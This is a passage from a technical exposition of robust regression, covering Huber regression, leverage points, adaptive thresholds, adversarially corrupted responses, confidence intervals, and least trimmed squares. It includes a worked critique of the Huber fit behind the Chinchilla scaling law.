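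Step 2 estimates the scale separately from the coefficients. One can also estimate both from a single criterion, as in the version that She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, analyse. It minimises

Σ ρ(rᵢ/σ)σ + cnσ/2

over b and σ together. Differentiating with respect to σ shows that at the minimum the average of ψ(rᵢ/σ)² equals c. On normal data with the true σ, that average is 0.71 for k = 1.345, so setting c = 0.71 makes σ an estimate of the standard deviation. The criterion is jointly convex in b and σ, which the alternation with the median is not known to minimise anything of the kind for. The median, however, tolerates a larger share of outliers, and it is the default in R and, according to SAS's *The ROBUSTREG Procedure*, in SAS too.

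Real data seldom have a single obvious outlier. Fox and Weisberg regress the prestige of 45 occupations on income and education. Least squares gives an income coefficient of 0.60 on the full data and 0.87 without two unusual occupations, ministers and railroad conductors. Huber regression on all 45 gives 0.70. It assigns weights below 0.8 to nine occupations, with ministers and conductors among the lowest, but a point with a low weight still has some influence on the fit.

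### One extra error term per point

There is another way to arrive at the same estimate, which starts from ordinary least squares and gives every observation its own error term γᵢ:

yᵢ = xᵢᵀb + γᵢ + noise.

A good point has γᵢ = 0 and an outlier has some other value. The model has n + p unknowns and only n observations, so least squares alone could set every γᵢ equal to yᵢ and fit the data perfectly. A penalty on the absolute values prevents this. With the scale fixed at 1, the problem is to minimise

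½ Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀb − γᵢ)² + k Σ |γᵢ|

over b and all the γᵢ. For a given b, each γᵢ appears in only two terms, ½(rᵢ − γᵢ)² + k|γᵢ|, so one can minimise over it separately:

- If |rᵢ| ≤ k, moving γᵢ away from zero adds more penalty than it saves in squared error. The best value is γᵢ = 0, and the cost is rᵢ²/2.
- If rᵢ > k, setting the derivative −(rᵢ − γᵢ) + k to zero gives γᵢ = rᵢ − k. The cost is k²/2 + k(rᵢ − k) = krᵢ − k²/2. Negative residuals work the same way with the signs reversed.

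These terms are the two pieces of the Huber loss, so minimising over b afterwards is Huber regression with the penalty as the threshold. She and Owen credit earlier versions of this result to Irène Gannaz and Anestis Antoniadis, and extend it to the criterion with a jointly estimated σ.

The penalised form leads to another algorithm, which subtracts the current γᵢ from the responses, fits the results by least squares, recomputes each γᵢ from the new residuals, and repeats. For the point (3, 30), γ ends at 25.84, so the final least-squares fit uses a response of 4.16 there. These adjusted responses are the regression counterpart of the adjusted data in Huber's location estimate. X never changes, so the program factorises it once, and each round takes on the order of np operations. Reweighting takes on the order of np² operations per round because the matrix changes every time.

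She and Owen wanted the γᵢ themselves, as a list of the outliers. A small change to the six points shows why this list is unreliable.

### Leverage points

If the five clean points stay the same and the bad one is replaced with (100, 0), least squares gives a slope of 55/10,055 = 0.0055 instead of 1. Huber regression with k = 1 and scale 1 gives 0.0015, which is slightly worse.

At the true slope, the clean residuals are zero and the bad one is −100. The function ψ caps it at −1, but the estimating equation multiplies that by the covariate, so the bad point still pulls with a force of 100. The five clean points can pull back with at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The slope must fall until the bad point's residual is well below the cap. Near zero, the residual of (1, 1) is 1 − b, just inside the cap, and the other four clean residuals exceed it. The balance is

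(1 − b) + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 100 × 100b,

which gives b = 15/10,001 = 0.0015.

| Point | Residual at b = 0.0015 | Weight | Error term γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (3, 3) | 3.00 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| (4, 4) | 3.99 | 0.25 | 2.99 |
| (5, 5) | 4.99 | 0.20 | 3.99 |
| (100, 0) | −0.15 | 1 | 0 |

The bad point ends up with the smallest residual and full weight, while four of the five clean points look like outliers. Huber regression does worse than least squares here because it caps the large residuals, which now belong to the clean data. A smaller threshold makes the fit worse, and in the limit, absolute error, the line passes exactly through the bad point. Estimating the scale doesn't help either. The median absolute residual of the least-squares fit is 2.5, so the scale estimate s is 3.7 and the threshold with k = 1.345 is 5.0. Hardly any residual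 reaches it, and the slope goes back to 0.0055.

The fitted line passes within 0.15 of the bad point (100, y) for any y, so changing y can move the slope arbitrarily far. One bad point is therefore enough for breakdown, and the breakdown point tends to zero as the sample grows, whereas that of Huber's location estimate reaches 1/2. A bad point with a less extreme covariate can have a limited effect. At (10, 0), its pull on the slope is at most 10, less than the clean points' 15, and Huber regression gives a slope of 0.82, compared with 0.35 for least squares. If the response there is −1,000, Huber regression still gives 0.82, but least squares gives −64.

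She and Owen found the same failure in an artificial data set of 75 points that Hawkins, Bradu and Kass published in 1984. Points 1 to 10 are outliers with a true γ of 10, and points 11 to 14 are good leverage points. The absolute-value penalty estimated γ as 0 for the ten outliers and between −7.6 and −9.7 for the four good leverage points. No choice of threshold corrected this. A different rule, which sets γᵢ to zero when the residual is small and to the whole residual when it is large, identified all ten outliers and no other points. That rule corresponds to a nonconvex penalty, so the result depends on the starting point, and She and Owen generally start from a robust preliminary fit.

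### A threshold that grows with the sample

Huber regression can also be used when none of the data are wrong. For example, an insurer may need the average yearly cost of each type of policy, expensive claims included, when most policies cost it little and a few cost a great deal. Least squares targets this average, but a handful of large claims can make the estimate far too high in any one sample. Huber regression with a fixed threshold gives steadier estimates, but it underestimates the average however much data there is, because the noise is asymmetric and the cap cuts off more on the high side than on the low side.

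Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, let the threshold k grow with the sample size n. They assume noise with mean zero at every value of the covariates and a finite moment of order 1 + δ, so that δ = 1 means finite variance. The error then combines the bias from capping, which is at most of order k^(−δ) and shrinks as k grows, with random error, which large observations inflate when k is large. When the variance is finite, a threshold proportional to √(n/t) best balances the two, where t sets the confidence level. With probability at least 1 − (2p + 1)e^(−t), the error in the coefficients is then at most a constant times √(pt/n).

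Up to constants, this is the guarantee that least squares has with normal noise. With five covariates, cutting the risk of a larger error from 1% to 0.01% raises the bound by less than a third. If the noise is assumed only to have finite variance, the corresponding bound for least squares from Chebyshev's inequality grows tenfold. If the variance is infinite, the error is only guaranteed to shrink as n^(−δ/(1+δ)), which is n^(−1/3) for δ = 1/2. Sun and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the slower rate is unavoidable. Their upper bound also grows with the largest covariate in the data, so leverage remains a problem.

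A threshold that grows with the sample size is the wrong remedy for contamination, and Sun and colleagues say explicitly that their notion of robustness differs from Huber's. *Distributed Adaptive Huber Regression* (2021) gives the threshold for finite variance σ² as a multiple of σ√(n/(p + log n)). With five covariates and a multiple of 1, that is 9.2σ for 1,000 observations and 78σ for 100,000. Suppose 1% of the responses are wrong and lie far above the rest, whatever the covariates. If the covariates are centred and the noise is otherwise normal, the wrong responses shift the fitted intercept by about 0.02σ at k = 1.345σ, 0.09σ at 9.2σ and 0.79σ at 78σ, so the growing threshold gives a worse estimate for the larger sample. An analyst therefore has to decide whether extreme responses are mistakes or rare but genuine events, which the data alone may not reveal.

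### Corrupted rewards and attacked systems

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) studies a learner who chooses an action in each of T rounds, such as which advertisement to show. Each action has a vector of d known features, and its expected reward is a linear function of them with unknown coefficients. The noise may be heavy-tailed, and an adversary may also alter the observed rewards, as click fraud does, by a total of C over all rounds.

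The algorithm divides each prediction error by its own scale before applying the Huber loss. That scale grows with C and with the learner's uncertainty in the direction of the action's features. A reward for an action unlike the earlier ones, which would be a leverage point in an ordinary regression, therefore has less influence on the estimate. The learner also makes a single update per round instead of refitting all past data, so the computation per round stays constant. If the noise has finite variance, the regret (the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action) is at most of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors. Total corruption up to about √T therefore adds no more to the bound than the noise does. This model limits the total size of the corruption, unlike a contamination fraction, which limits the number of bad points but lets each be arbitrarily large.

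Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes*, consider a system, such as a power grid, whose next state is a linear combination of known functions of its current state plus a disturbance. The task is to estimate the coefficients from one recorded run of T steps, without knowing which of two kinds of disturbance is present:

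- *Noise.* Every step has an independent disturbance with mean zero. The error of Huber regression shrinks as 1/√T, the best possible rate, provided that small disturbances are common enough and that either the noise is symmetric or the system is linear.
- *Attacks.* An adversary who sees the state adds any disturbance at all, but only at random steps with a probability below one half, and the other steps have no disturbance. The error is then at most proportional to the threshold.

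An attack can throw the system into an extreme state, which becomes the covariate of the next step. But the record of that state is correct, so the next step is a leverage point with good information. Kim and Lavaei recommend the smallest threshold that leaves a fair share of ordinary noise below it. In a simulation of 2,500 steps, with attacks at 40% of them, minimizing absolute error recovered the system exactly after about 100 steps, while Huber regression kept a small constant error, far below that of least squares.

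Both guarantees cover only one kind of disturbance at a time. In *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes*, Kim and Lavaei (2026) prove that when symmetric noise and attacks occur together, no estimator that minimises a single convex, symmetric loss of the residuals is guaranteed to converge to the true coefficients. This covers least squares, absolute error and Huber regression, and it holds for any positive attack probability. The adversary aligns each attack with the current covariates, so that all the attacks pull the coefficients the same way and never average out. Kim and Lavaei instead fit by absolute error, discard the time steps with large residuals and apply least squares to the rest. This works well when the attacks are much larger than the noise, but smaller attacks can remain in the data.

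### The Chinchilla scaling law

A widely cited Huber fit of recent years concerns the training of language models. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and used the results to find the best N and D for a given amount of computation. They then trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. One of their three methods fitted the formula

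L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

by minimising the Huber loss of the difference between the predicted and observed log L, with a threshold of 0.001. A prediction that is 0.1% off already reaches the linear part, so the criterion is close to absolute error. The formula is not linear in its exponents, which means that the objective can have several local minima even though the Huber loss is convex. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, from a grid of starting points and kept the best result.

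The formula implies that the best model size grows as the amount of computation raised to the power a = β/(α + β). The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49. The Huber fit gave 0.46, with an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the lower value partly to the Huber loss, which gave the smaller training runs less weight, as outliers.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from the colours and positions in a published figure, set five aside and repeated the fit. They got an exponent of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. An interval as narrow as the original one would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors then confirmed the main cause: the program had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them, and the optimiser had stopped before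 it converged.

Dividing an objective by 400 does not move its minimum, but optimisers usually stop when the objective or its slope changes by less than a fixed tolerance, so they can stop too early when the objective is small. With a Huber threshold of 0.001, the losses are already tiny, since a run whose prediction is 1% off contributes about 0.00001. Stopping too early also explains the narrow interval. Hoffmann and colleagues computed it by refitting to random subsets of the data, and each refit stopped near its starting values.

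| | Original fit | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The replication thus agrees with the other two methods and with how Chinchilla was trained. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the term B/D^β by 13% at 100 billion tokens. To compare the fits, Besiroglu and colleagues treated the Huber loss as a negative log-likelihood, which assumes that the errors follow Huber's least favourable distribution, with a normal centre and exponential tails. By this measure, rounding accounted for most of the poor fit, but the unrounded original values still fit significantly worse than the new ones.

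The five excluded points illustrate the leverage problem. These runs had the lowest ratios in the data, fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and unusually high losses. Including them moves the Huber estimate of β from 0.366 to 0.452 and raises its standard error from 0.02 to 0.05, although they make up only 2% of the data. The recommended ratio changes less, to 25.6 tokens per parameter.

The procedure is still in common use. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001 and also settled on 0.001. The gain over least squares can be modest. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Huber fit had a 15% lower error than a squared-error fit on one set of held-out runs and a 1% lower error on another, with error measured by the Huber loss. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) again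 defines the objective as an average over the runs and minimises it with a version of L-BFGS at its default settings. With this combination, the optimiser's convergence is worth checking.

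## Regression when only the responses are corrupted

The leverage point (100, 0) ruined Huber regression because its covariate was wrong. In many data sets, the covariates cannot be corrupted. In a drug trial, for example, the experimenter sets the doses, and only the measured reactions can be wrong. Each point contributes at most k|xᵢ| in absolute value to the sum in the estimating equation Σxᵢψ(rᵢ/s) = 0, and corrupting only the responses cannot make |xᵢ| large.

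To see how much this helps, take one covariate with a standard normal distribution and fit the slope by absolute error, the limit of Huber regression for a very small threshold. This is also called median regression. Suppose an adversary controls a fraction ε of the responses and sends each one to plus or minus infinity, whichever pulls the slope up. Averaged over all points, the upward pull is 0.80ε, since the mean of |x| is 0.80. If the fitted slope is too high by b, the good points pull it back with a force of

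0.80(1 − ε)(b/σ) / √(1 + (b/σ)²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the ordinary noise. In a large sample the two forces balance at

b = σε/√(1 − 2ε).

This bias is 0.01σ at ε = 1%, 0.11σ at 10% and 0.35σ at 25%. It becomes infinite only at ε = 50%, whereas a single bad point can make it infinite if the point's covariate can be wrong too.

### How the errors may depend on the covariates

More data do not reduce this bias, but a different estimator might. Whether one can depends on how the errors relate to the covariates.

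Sparse additive outliers are the hardest case. The responses follow the model with one extra error term per point, yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + noise + γᵢ. An adversary who has seen all the covariates and noise can set up to εn of the γᵢ to any values. In the adaptive and oblivious models defined earlier, each point is instead corrupted at random with probability ε, and the errors may depend on x only in the adaptive model.

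With sparse outliers, every owner of a very large house could lie about its price, whereas with adaptive contamination at ε = 10%, nine in ten of them still report it truthfully. This difference affects what one can estimate. The table assumes independent standard normal covariates and omits constant factors.

| | Sparse additive outliers | Adaptive contamination | Oblivious contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
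| Who picks the bad points | The adversary | Chance | Chance |
| What the errors may depend on | Covariates and noise | Covariates | Neither |
| Best possible error | σ(√(p/n) + ε) | σ(√(p/n) + ε/√log(nε²/p + e)) | σ√(p/n)/(1 − ε) |
| Error of known fast algorithms | The same, up to a logarithm | σ(√(p/n) + ε) | The same |
| Error vanishes at a fixed small ε | No | Yes, very slowly | Yes |

Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) compare seven contamination models and find that adaptive contamination is the most severe one under which the error can still vanish. They credit the guarantee for sparse outliers to a 2019 analysis of Huber regression by Arnak Dalalyan and Philip Thompson. That analysis took its matching lower bound from work on Huber contamination, which is neither weaker nor stronger than the sparse-outlier model, so the 2026 paper gives a new proof of the bound.

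### Discarding the largest residuals

An early line of algorithms for corrupt responses did not use the Huber loss. When Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares in 1805, he advised rejecting equations with inadmissibly large errors and solving the rest again. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, turned this advice into an algorithm with a guarantee, which they call TORRENT:

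1. Fit all the points by least squares.
2. Compute the residuals of all n points under the current fit.
3. Keep the points with the smallest absolute residuals and set aside a fixed share, which must be at least ε.
4. Refit to the points kept, and return to step 2 until their residuals are negligible.

In the earlier example, five points lie on the line y = x and a sixth is recorded as (3, 30). The bad point has by far the largest residual after the first fit, so the algorithm discards it, and the second fit gives a slope of exactly 1. If the bad point is (100, 0) instead, the algorithm discards (5, 5), gets a slope of 0.003, and discards (5, 5) again in every later round.

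The guarantee excludes such data by requiring that no small group of points accounts for too much of the covariates' spread. Normal covariates meet this requirement with high probability if n is at least a constant multiple of p and the discarded share is below 1/65. The error then shrinks geometrically, and the algorithm recovers the coefficients exactly, even if the adversary chose the errors after seeing the covariates and the true coefficients. This is consistent with the table because the good responses here have no noise (σ = 0). The limit of 1/65 is due more to the proof than to the method. In an experiment with 50,000 covariates and about 40% of the responses corrupted, a variant of TORRENT ran 20 times faster than the best solver based on absolute-value penalties and had a lower error.

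As in location estimation, no method can work once half the responses are corrupted, because an adversary who sees the covariates could set that half to the values that some other coefficients would produce.

Oblivious errors cannot create a second line in this way, so the limit of one half does not apply to them. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer, 2020) summarises earlier results on thresholding. A 2017 algorithm by Bhatia and three co-authors also handled ordinary noise, and its error tends to zero as the sample grows, but it needed a clean share above some fixed constant. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) adapts the threshold to the data and adds randomness, which helps the algorithm escape wrong solutions like the one above. The method runs in nearly linear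 time and tolerates noise without a finite variance. The clean share can shrink as the sample size n grows, but no faster than 1/log n, which is 7% for a million points if constants are ignored.

### When most of the responses are corrupt

Huber regression tolerates a much smaller clean share. Write α = 1 − ε for that share. d'Orsi and colleagues prove that with independent standard normal covariates and at least a constant times p/α² points, the error of Huber regression is at most of order

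σ√(p/(nα²)) = σ√(p/(n(1 − ε)²)).

With 20 covariates and a million points, the requirement allows a clean share as low as about 0.5%, again ignoring constants. The bad errors can have any size and any distribution, as long as they are independent of the covariates.

The proof compares two properties of the total loss near the true coefficients:

- *Its slope.* At the true coefficients, each residual is just the error of that point, and the slope is the average of ψ(errorᵢ)xᵢ. The cap limits the first factor. The second is independent of it and as likely to point one way as the other, so the pulls largely cancel. Their average has length of order √(p/n), however large the errors are.
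- *Its curvature.* The Huber loss is curved only where a residual lies below the threshold. Bad points far from the line add no curvature, but they do not take any away either. The good points alone supply a curvature of order α.

The distance from the truth to the minimum is at most about twice the slope divided by the curvature, which gives a bound of order √(p/n)/α. With least squares, every point would contribute curvature, but corrupted responses could make the slope arbitrarily large.

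This argument requires the loss to stay curved over a wide enough region around the truth. A covariate vector has length about √p, so a change of size 1/√p in the coefficients can move some good point's residual by 1, possibly past the threshold. An analysis from 2014 considered only changes up to this size and needed on the order of p²/α² points. d'Orsi and colleagues show that most good points still have residuals below the threshold after a much larger change, which reduces the p² to p.

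Suppose 950,000 of a million responses are wrong by enormous amounts unrelated to the covariates. With k = 1.345σ, the variance formula for M-estimators gives each coefficient a standard error of about 0.03σ, compared with 0.001σ for least squares on a million clean responses.

No estimator can improve on the factor 1/α in general. The density of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/α is everywhere at least α times the density of one with the same mean and standard deviation σ. The adversary can therefore choose the bad errors so that the mixture of good and bad errors has the wider normal distribution. The analyst then faces an ordinary regression with noise of standard deviation σ/α, for which the best possible error is σ√(p/n)/α.

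With one covariate there is an even simpler estimator. Dividing each response by its covariate gives

yᵢ/xᵢ = β + errorᵢ/xᵢ.

Since xᵢ is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the error, the last term is symmetric about zero even if all the errors are positive. The median of the ratios therefore converges to β. For p covariates, d'Orsi and colleagues take the median of yᵢ/xᵢⱼ for each covariate j, subtract the fitted values from the responses, and repeat on fresh data. The effects of the other covariates act as noise in the first round, and this noise shrinks with each further round. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length of the coefficient vector, for which the user must supply an upper bound. The method takes on the order of np steps in total, and its squared error exceeds that of Huber regression by at most a factor of order log p.

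The covariates do not have to be normal. A second theorem covers any fixed table of covariates if the errors are independent and symmetric and no combination of the columns is concentrated on a few points. For example, if only three houses in a data set have a lift, and 95% of the prices are wrong, all three prices are probably wrong and nobody can estimate the value of a lift. One-sided errors bias the estimated intercept but not the slopes, because the intercept's covariate equals 1 at every point, so the effects of the errors add up instead of cancelling.

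### Good responses without noise

If the good responses contain no noise, much less data should be enough. With one covariate, all the good ratios yᵢ/xᵢ equal β exactly. Among 500 points with a clean share α of 1%, about five ratios coincide, so the analyst can find β by looking for the repeated value. With p covariates, the analyst looks instead for p + 1 points that satisfy the same linear equation exactly, which bad points would not do by chance. On the order of p/α points suffice for such a set to exist. Finding it is harder, since with p = 20, 3,000 points contain more than 10⁵³ sets of 21.

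Known fast algorithms need on the order of p/α² points, and they also work when the good responses are noisy. For 20 covariates and a clean share of 1%, that means 200,000 points instead of 2,000, up to constants. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that fast algorithms need the extra factor 1/α. The evidence is a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which never use individual data points, only averages of bounded functions of the data, each known up to a small error. Gradient descent and most M-estimators are of this kind. The number of averages stands for the computing time, and their precision stands for the sample size.

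They prove that any such algorithm needs either a number of queries that grows faster than any power of p, or at least one query as precise as an average over about √p/α² points, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, that is about 45,000 points. In the hard case, the errors are multiples of a small spacing proportional to α, and their probabilities follow a bell curve. A share α of the errors is then exactly zero, as the model requires. But averages are almost the same under these errors as under continuous normal noise of standard deviation 1. With continuous noise, even detecting coefficients of length about α takes on the order of √p/α² points.

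The lower bound establishes the dependence on α for this class of algorithms, but it grows only as √p, while the known methods need a number of points proportional to p. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that the true dependence on p is linear, which would make the known algorithms optimal among fast ones. Proving this requires a different hard case, because about √p/α² points are enough to efficiently solve the testing problem used for the current bound. The bound also does not cover methods that solve exact equations between individual points, as Gaussian elimination does.

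### Errors that depend on the covariates

Under adaptive contamination, median regression has the bias computed at the start, 0.11σ at ε = 10%. The way to reduce this bias is to rely on points with large covariates, which robust methods usually downweight.

Suppose two lines through the origin have slopes that differ by 0.1σ, so their heights at a given x differ by 0.1σ|x|. An adversary who corrupts 10% of the responses at that x can make the two lines look identical there only if the heights differ by less than about 0.28σ. The lines can therefore be told apart only where |x| exceeds about 2.8. With sparse outliers, the adversary could corrupt more than 10% of the responses at these rare large values of x, and the advantage would disappear.

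For one covariate, the 2026 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore applies median regression only to the points with |x| ≥ t. The error is at most of order

(σ/t)(e^(t²/2)/√n + ε).

A larger t reduces the effect of contamination but leaves fewer points, so the random error, e^(t²/2)/√n, grows. Setting t = √(½ log(nε² + e)) gives the optimal rate, in which ε/√log(nε² + e) replaces ε.

For n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, nε² is 10,000 and the square root of its logarithm is 3.03. The contamination term thus falls from 0.1σ to 0.033σ, about a threefold gain. Since the rate ignores constants, it is worth computing the worst-case bias directly, with the same adversary as before:

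| Points used | Number of points | Worst bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.112σ | 0.001σ |
| x beyond ±2.15 (the formula's choice) | 32,000 | 0.055σ | 0.003σ |
| x beyond ±3.5 | 465 | 0.037σ | 0.017σ |

The formula's threshold halves the bias. Reducing it threefold requires a threshold of 3.5, which discards all but 465 of the million points. Further improvement with n is extremely slow, and a sixfold gain in the rate at the same ε would require n to be about 4 × 10¹⁷.

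The gain depends on how often large covariates occur. If the covariates have Laplace tails, which are heavier than normal tails, the contamination term is ε/log(nε²/p + e), without the square root. In the example, the factor is then 9 instead of 3. Heavier tails do not bring this benefit when the covariates may be corrupt.

With many covariates, selecting the longest vectors does not work. Normal vectors with 100 components nearly all have lengths between 8 and 12, so a length threshold keeps almost all of them or almost none. A point is informative when its x is large in the direction in which the fit is wrong, so each direction has its own set of informative points. The optimal estimator therefore checks every direction v. For a candidate b, it counts the points with |vᵀx| ≥ t whose residual has the same sign as vᵀx. At the true coefficients, the signs match for about half of the clean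 points with |vᵀx| ≥ t, whatever the direction. The estimator picks the b whose smallest count over all directions is largest. It achieves the rate in the table, and a standard procedure can choose t when ε is unknown. However, the search over directions is infeasible when p is large.

Median regression can be computed by linear programming, and its error is of order σ(√(p/n) + ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that fast algorithms cannot improve on this error by more than a constant factor. To reach an error of σδ with δ well below ε, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a precision that corresponds to about p^(cε²/δ²) data points, for some constant c. The optimal estimator needs only on the order of (p/ε²)e^(ε²/δ²) points, which is linear in p.

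In the hard case, the adversary chooses the bad responses so that, among points with the same y, the covariates match a standard normal in every direction up to about the first ε²/δ² moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on). Only a higher moment in one unknown direction reveals the coefficients. The number of such moments to examine grows as p to the power of their order, so halving δ roughly quadruples the exponent. The same construction defeats tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data. The evidence is strong, but it covers only two broad classes of algorithms.

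The faster rate also contradicts an incorrect lower bound of order σ(√(p/n) + ε) that Geoffrey Chinot published for this model in 2020. His bound implied that clean covariates bring no gain, even with unlimited computing time. Diakonikolas and colleagues traced the error to the contaminated distribution in his proof, which changes the distribution of the covariates. The proof therefore applies to a more severe model, in which some covariates are also corrupt. Chinot's wider conclusion about sparse outliers still holds, because the adversary in the sparse-outlier model can choose which points to corrupt.

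### Confidence intervals without knowing ε

All these error bounds depend on ε, which an analyst rarely knows. The honest intervals for a location that Fraiman and colleagues computed also needed an upper limit on it. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, show that regression with oblivious contamination doesn't require one. To get an interval for the coefficient β of one covariate x, when w stands for the other covariates:

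1. Regress x on w by least squares and keep the residuals x̃. Ordinary least squares is safe here because the covariates are clean.
2. Regress y on x̃ and w with the Huber loss, and subtract the fitted contribution of w from y to get ỹ.
3. For each candidate value b, compute Σ tanh(x̃ᵢb − ỹᵢ)x̃ᵢ / √Σx̃ᵢ². The interval consists of all b for which this lies between −2.88 and 2.88 (for 95% confidence).

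The function tanh is a smooth version of Huber's ψ. It rises almost linearly near zero and levels off at ±1. Its smoothness makes it possible to bound the effect of estimation errors from step 2.

At the true coefficient, the sum in step 3 consists of the covariates' residuals multiplied by numbers between −1 and 1 that depend almost only on the noise. Its mean is close to zero and its standard deviation is at most about 1, whatever the bad errors are and however many there are, so the limits ±2.88 work for every ε. Contamination widens the interval, because moving b away from the truth changes the sum mainly through the good points, and with fewer of them the sum changes more slowly. The interval's length is of order 1/(√n(1 − ε)), which is the best possible order even when ε is known.

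By contrast, when the analyst estimates the location of a single sample, not knowing ε makes confidence intervals much wider. Xie and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Yuetian Luo and Chao Gao that intervals which must work for any ε up to some limit below one half cannot shrink faster than 1/√log n, even if the data are clean. Regression avoids this problem because symmetric covariates turn lopsided errors into symmetric ones, as in the median of ratios. If the covariates are not symmetric, the analyst can use differences between pairs of points, which are always symmetric.

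The theorem requires p²/(n(1 − ε)⁴) to be small, a much stronger condition than Huber regression needs for estimation. The method also worked in simulations where this condition did not hold. With 20 covariates, 200 or 1,000 observations and up to 80% of the errors replaced by values in the hundreds or tens of thousands, its intervals covered the true value at least 95% of the time. Intervals from least squares and from two permutation tests became very wide. Bootstrapping the residuals of a Huber regression also gave short intervals, but they covered the true value somewhat too rarely and took 25 to 180 times as long to compute.

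Xie and colleagues also tested 11 coefficients in a well-known data set on Boston house prices. Eight were significant at the 5% level with least squares, and six with the robust method. After the researchers corrupted 10% of the prices at random, four coefficients were still significant with the robust method: crime rate, pupil–teacher ratio, access to highways and number of rooms.

The results in this section all depend on the corruption being unrelated to the covariates. If it can depend on x and on the noise, a slope of 0 with clean data and a slope of 0.07 with 40% contamination can produce the same distribution. An interval valid for both cases must contain both slopes, however large the sample. If the covariates can be corrupted as well, one-third contamination can make a slope of 0.01 indistinguishable from a slope of 0.

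## Least trimmed squares and other high-breakdown regression

Capping the residuals is not enough when the covariates can be wrong too. The single leverage point (100, 0) changed the slope of the Huber regression from 1 to almost 0. In the 1970s, several statisticians tried to repair M-estimators by giving less weight to points with unusual covariates. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, notes that the breakdown point of these estimators is at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of coefficients, so with nine coefficients 10% of bad data can ruin the fit. Andrew Siegel's 1982 repeated median has a breakdown point of 50%, but replacing two covariates with their sum and difference can change its predictions.

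Rousseeuw's own idea came from the full name of least squares, which is the least *sum* of squares. Earlier robust methods had replaced the square and kept the sum. He kept the square and replaced the sum, in two ways:

- *Least median of squares* (LMS) minimises the median of the squared residuals.
- *Least trimmed squares* (LTS) minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, where h is usually a little more than n/2.

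For a straight line, LMS finds the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half of the points. Rousseeuw tried it on 30 good points near the line y = x + 2 and a cluster of 20 bad ones around (7, 2). Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and Huber's estimator and two of the weighted versions gave almost the same line. LMS gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09. The largest least-squares residuals belonged to good points, so deleting the worst-fitting points would have made the estimate worse.

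### Why almost half the data may be bad

Let the median be the h-th smallest value, where h = [n/2] + 1 and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose there are at least h good points, all within a vertical distance M of the true plane. The median squared residual at the true coefficients is then at most M², whatever the bad points are. The LMS fit minimizes the median squared residual, so at least h points also lie within M of it.

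If there are at most [n/2] − p + 1 bad points, at least p of those h points are good. The true and fitted planes are at most 2M apart at these p points. Since p points in general position determine a plane with p coefficients, the fitted coefficients cannot be arbitrarily far from the true ones.

One more bad point is enough for breakdown. The adversary picks a very steep plane through p − 1 good points and puts all the bad points on it, so h points have zero residuals. The breakdown point is therefore ([n/2] − p + 2)/n. With six coefficients, that is 30% for 20 points and 49.6% for 1,000. A slightly larger h raises the 30% to 40%, the maximum for any estimator that adjusts correctly when someone adds a linear function of the covariates to the responses.

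The same argument applies to LTS, because at the true coefficients the h smallest squared residuals sum to at most hM². Choosing a larger h lowers the breakdown point to about (n − h)/n. PhysioNet's *ltsregres*, a program for LTS, defaults to h ≈ 0.75n, which protects against up to roughly a quarter of the data being bad, not half.

### The concentration step

LTS would be easy to compute if one knew which h points to keep, but 50 points already have more than 10¹⁴ subsets of size 26. The usual method is the FAST-LTS algorithm, which Rousseeuw and Van Driessen (2006) described in *Computing LTS Regression for Large Data Sets*. In outline:

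1. Draw p points at random and fit a plane exactly through them.
2. Compute the residuals of all n points and keep the h points with the smallest ones.
3. Fit those h points by least squares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then start again from step 1 with new random points.
5. Continue steps 2 and 3 to convergence for the few best results, and return the one with the lowest cost.

Steps 2 and 3 together form the concentration step, which never increases the sum of squared residuals over the h points kept. Refitting minimizes the sum for the current h points, and switching to the h points closest to the new fit cannot increase it. Because there are finitely many subsets, the process stops, possibly at a local minimum.

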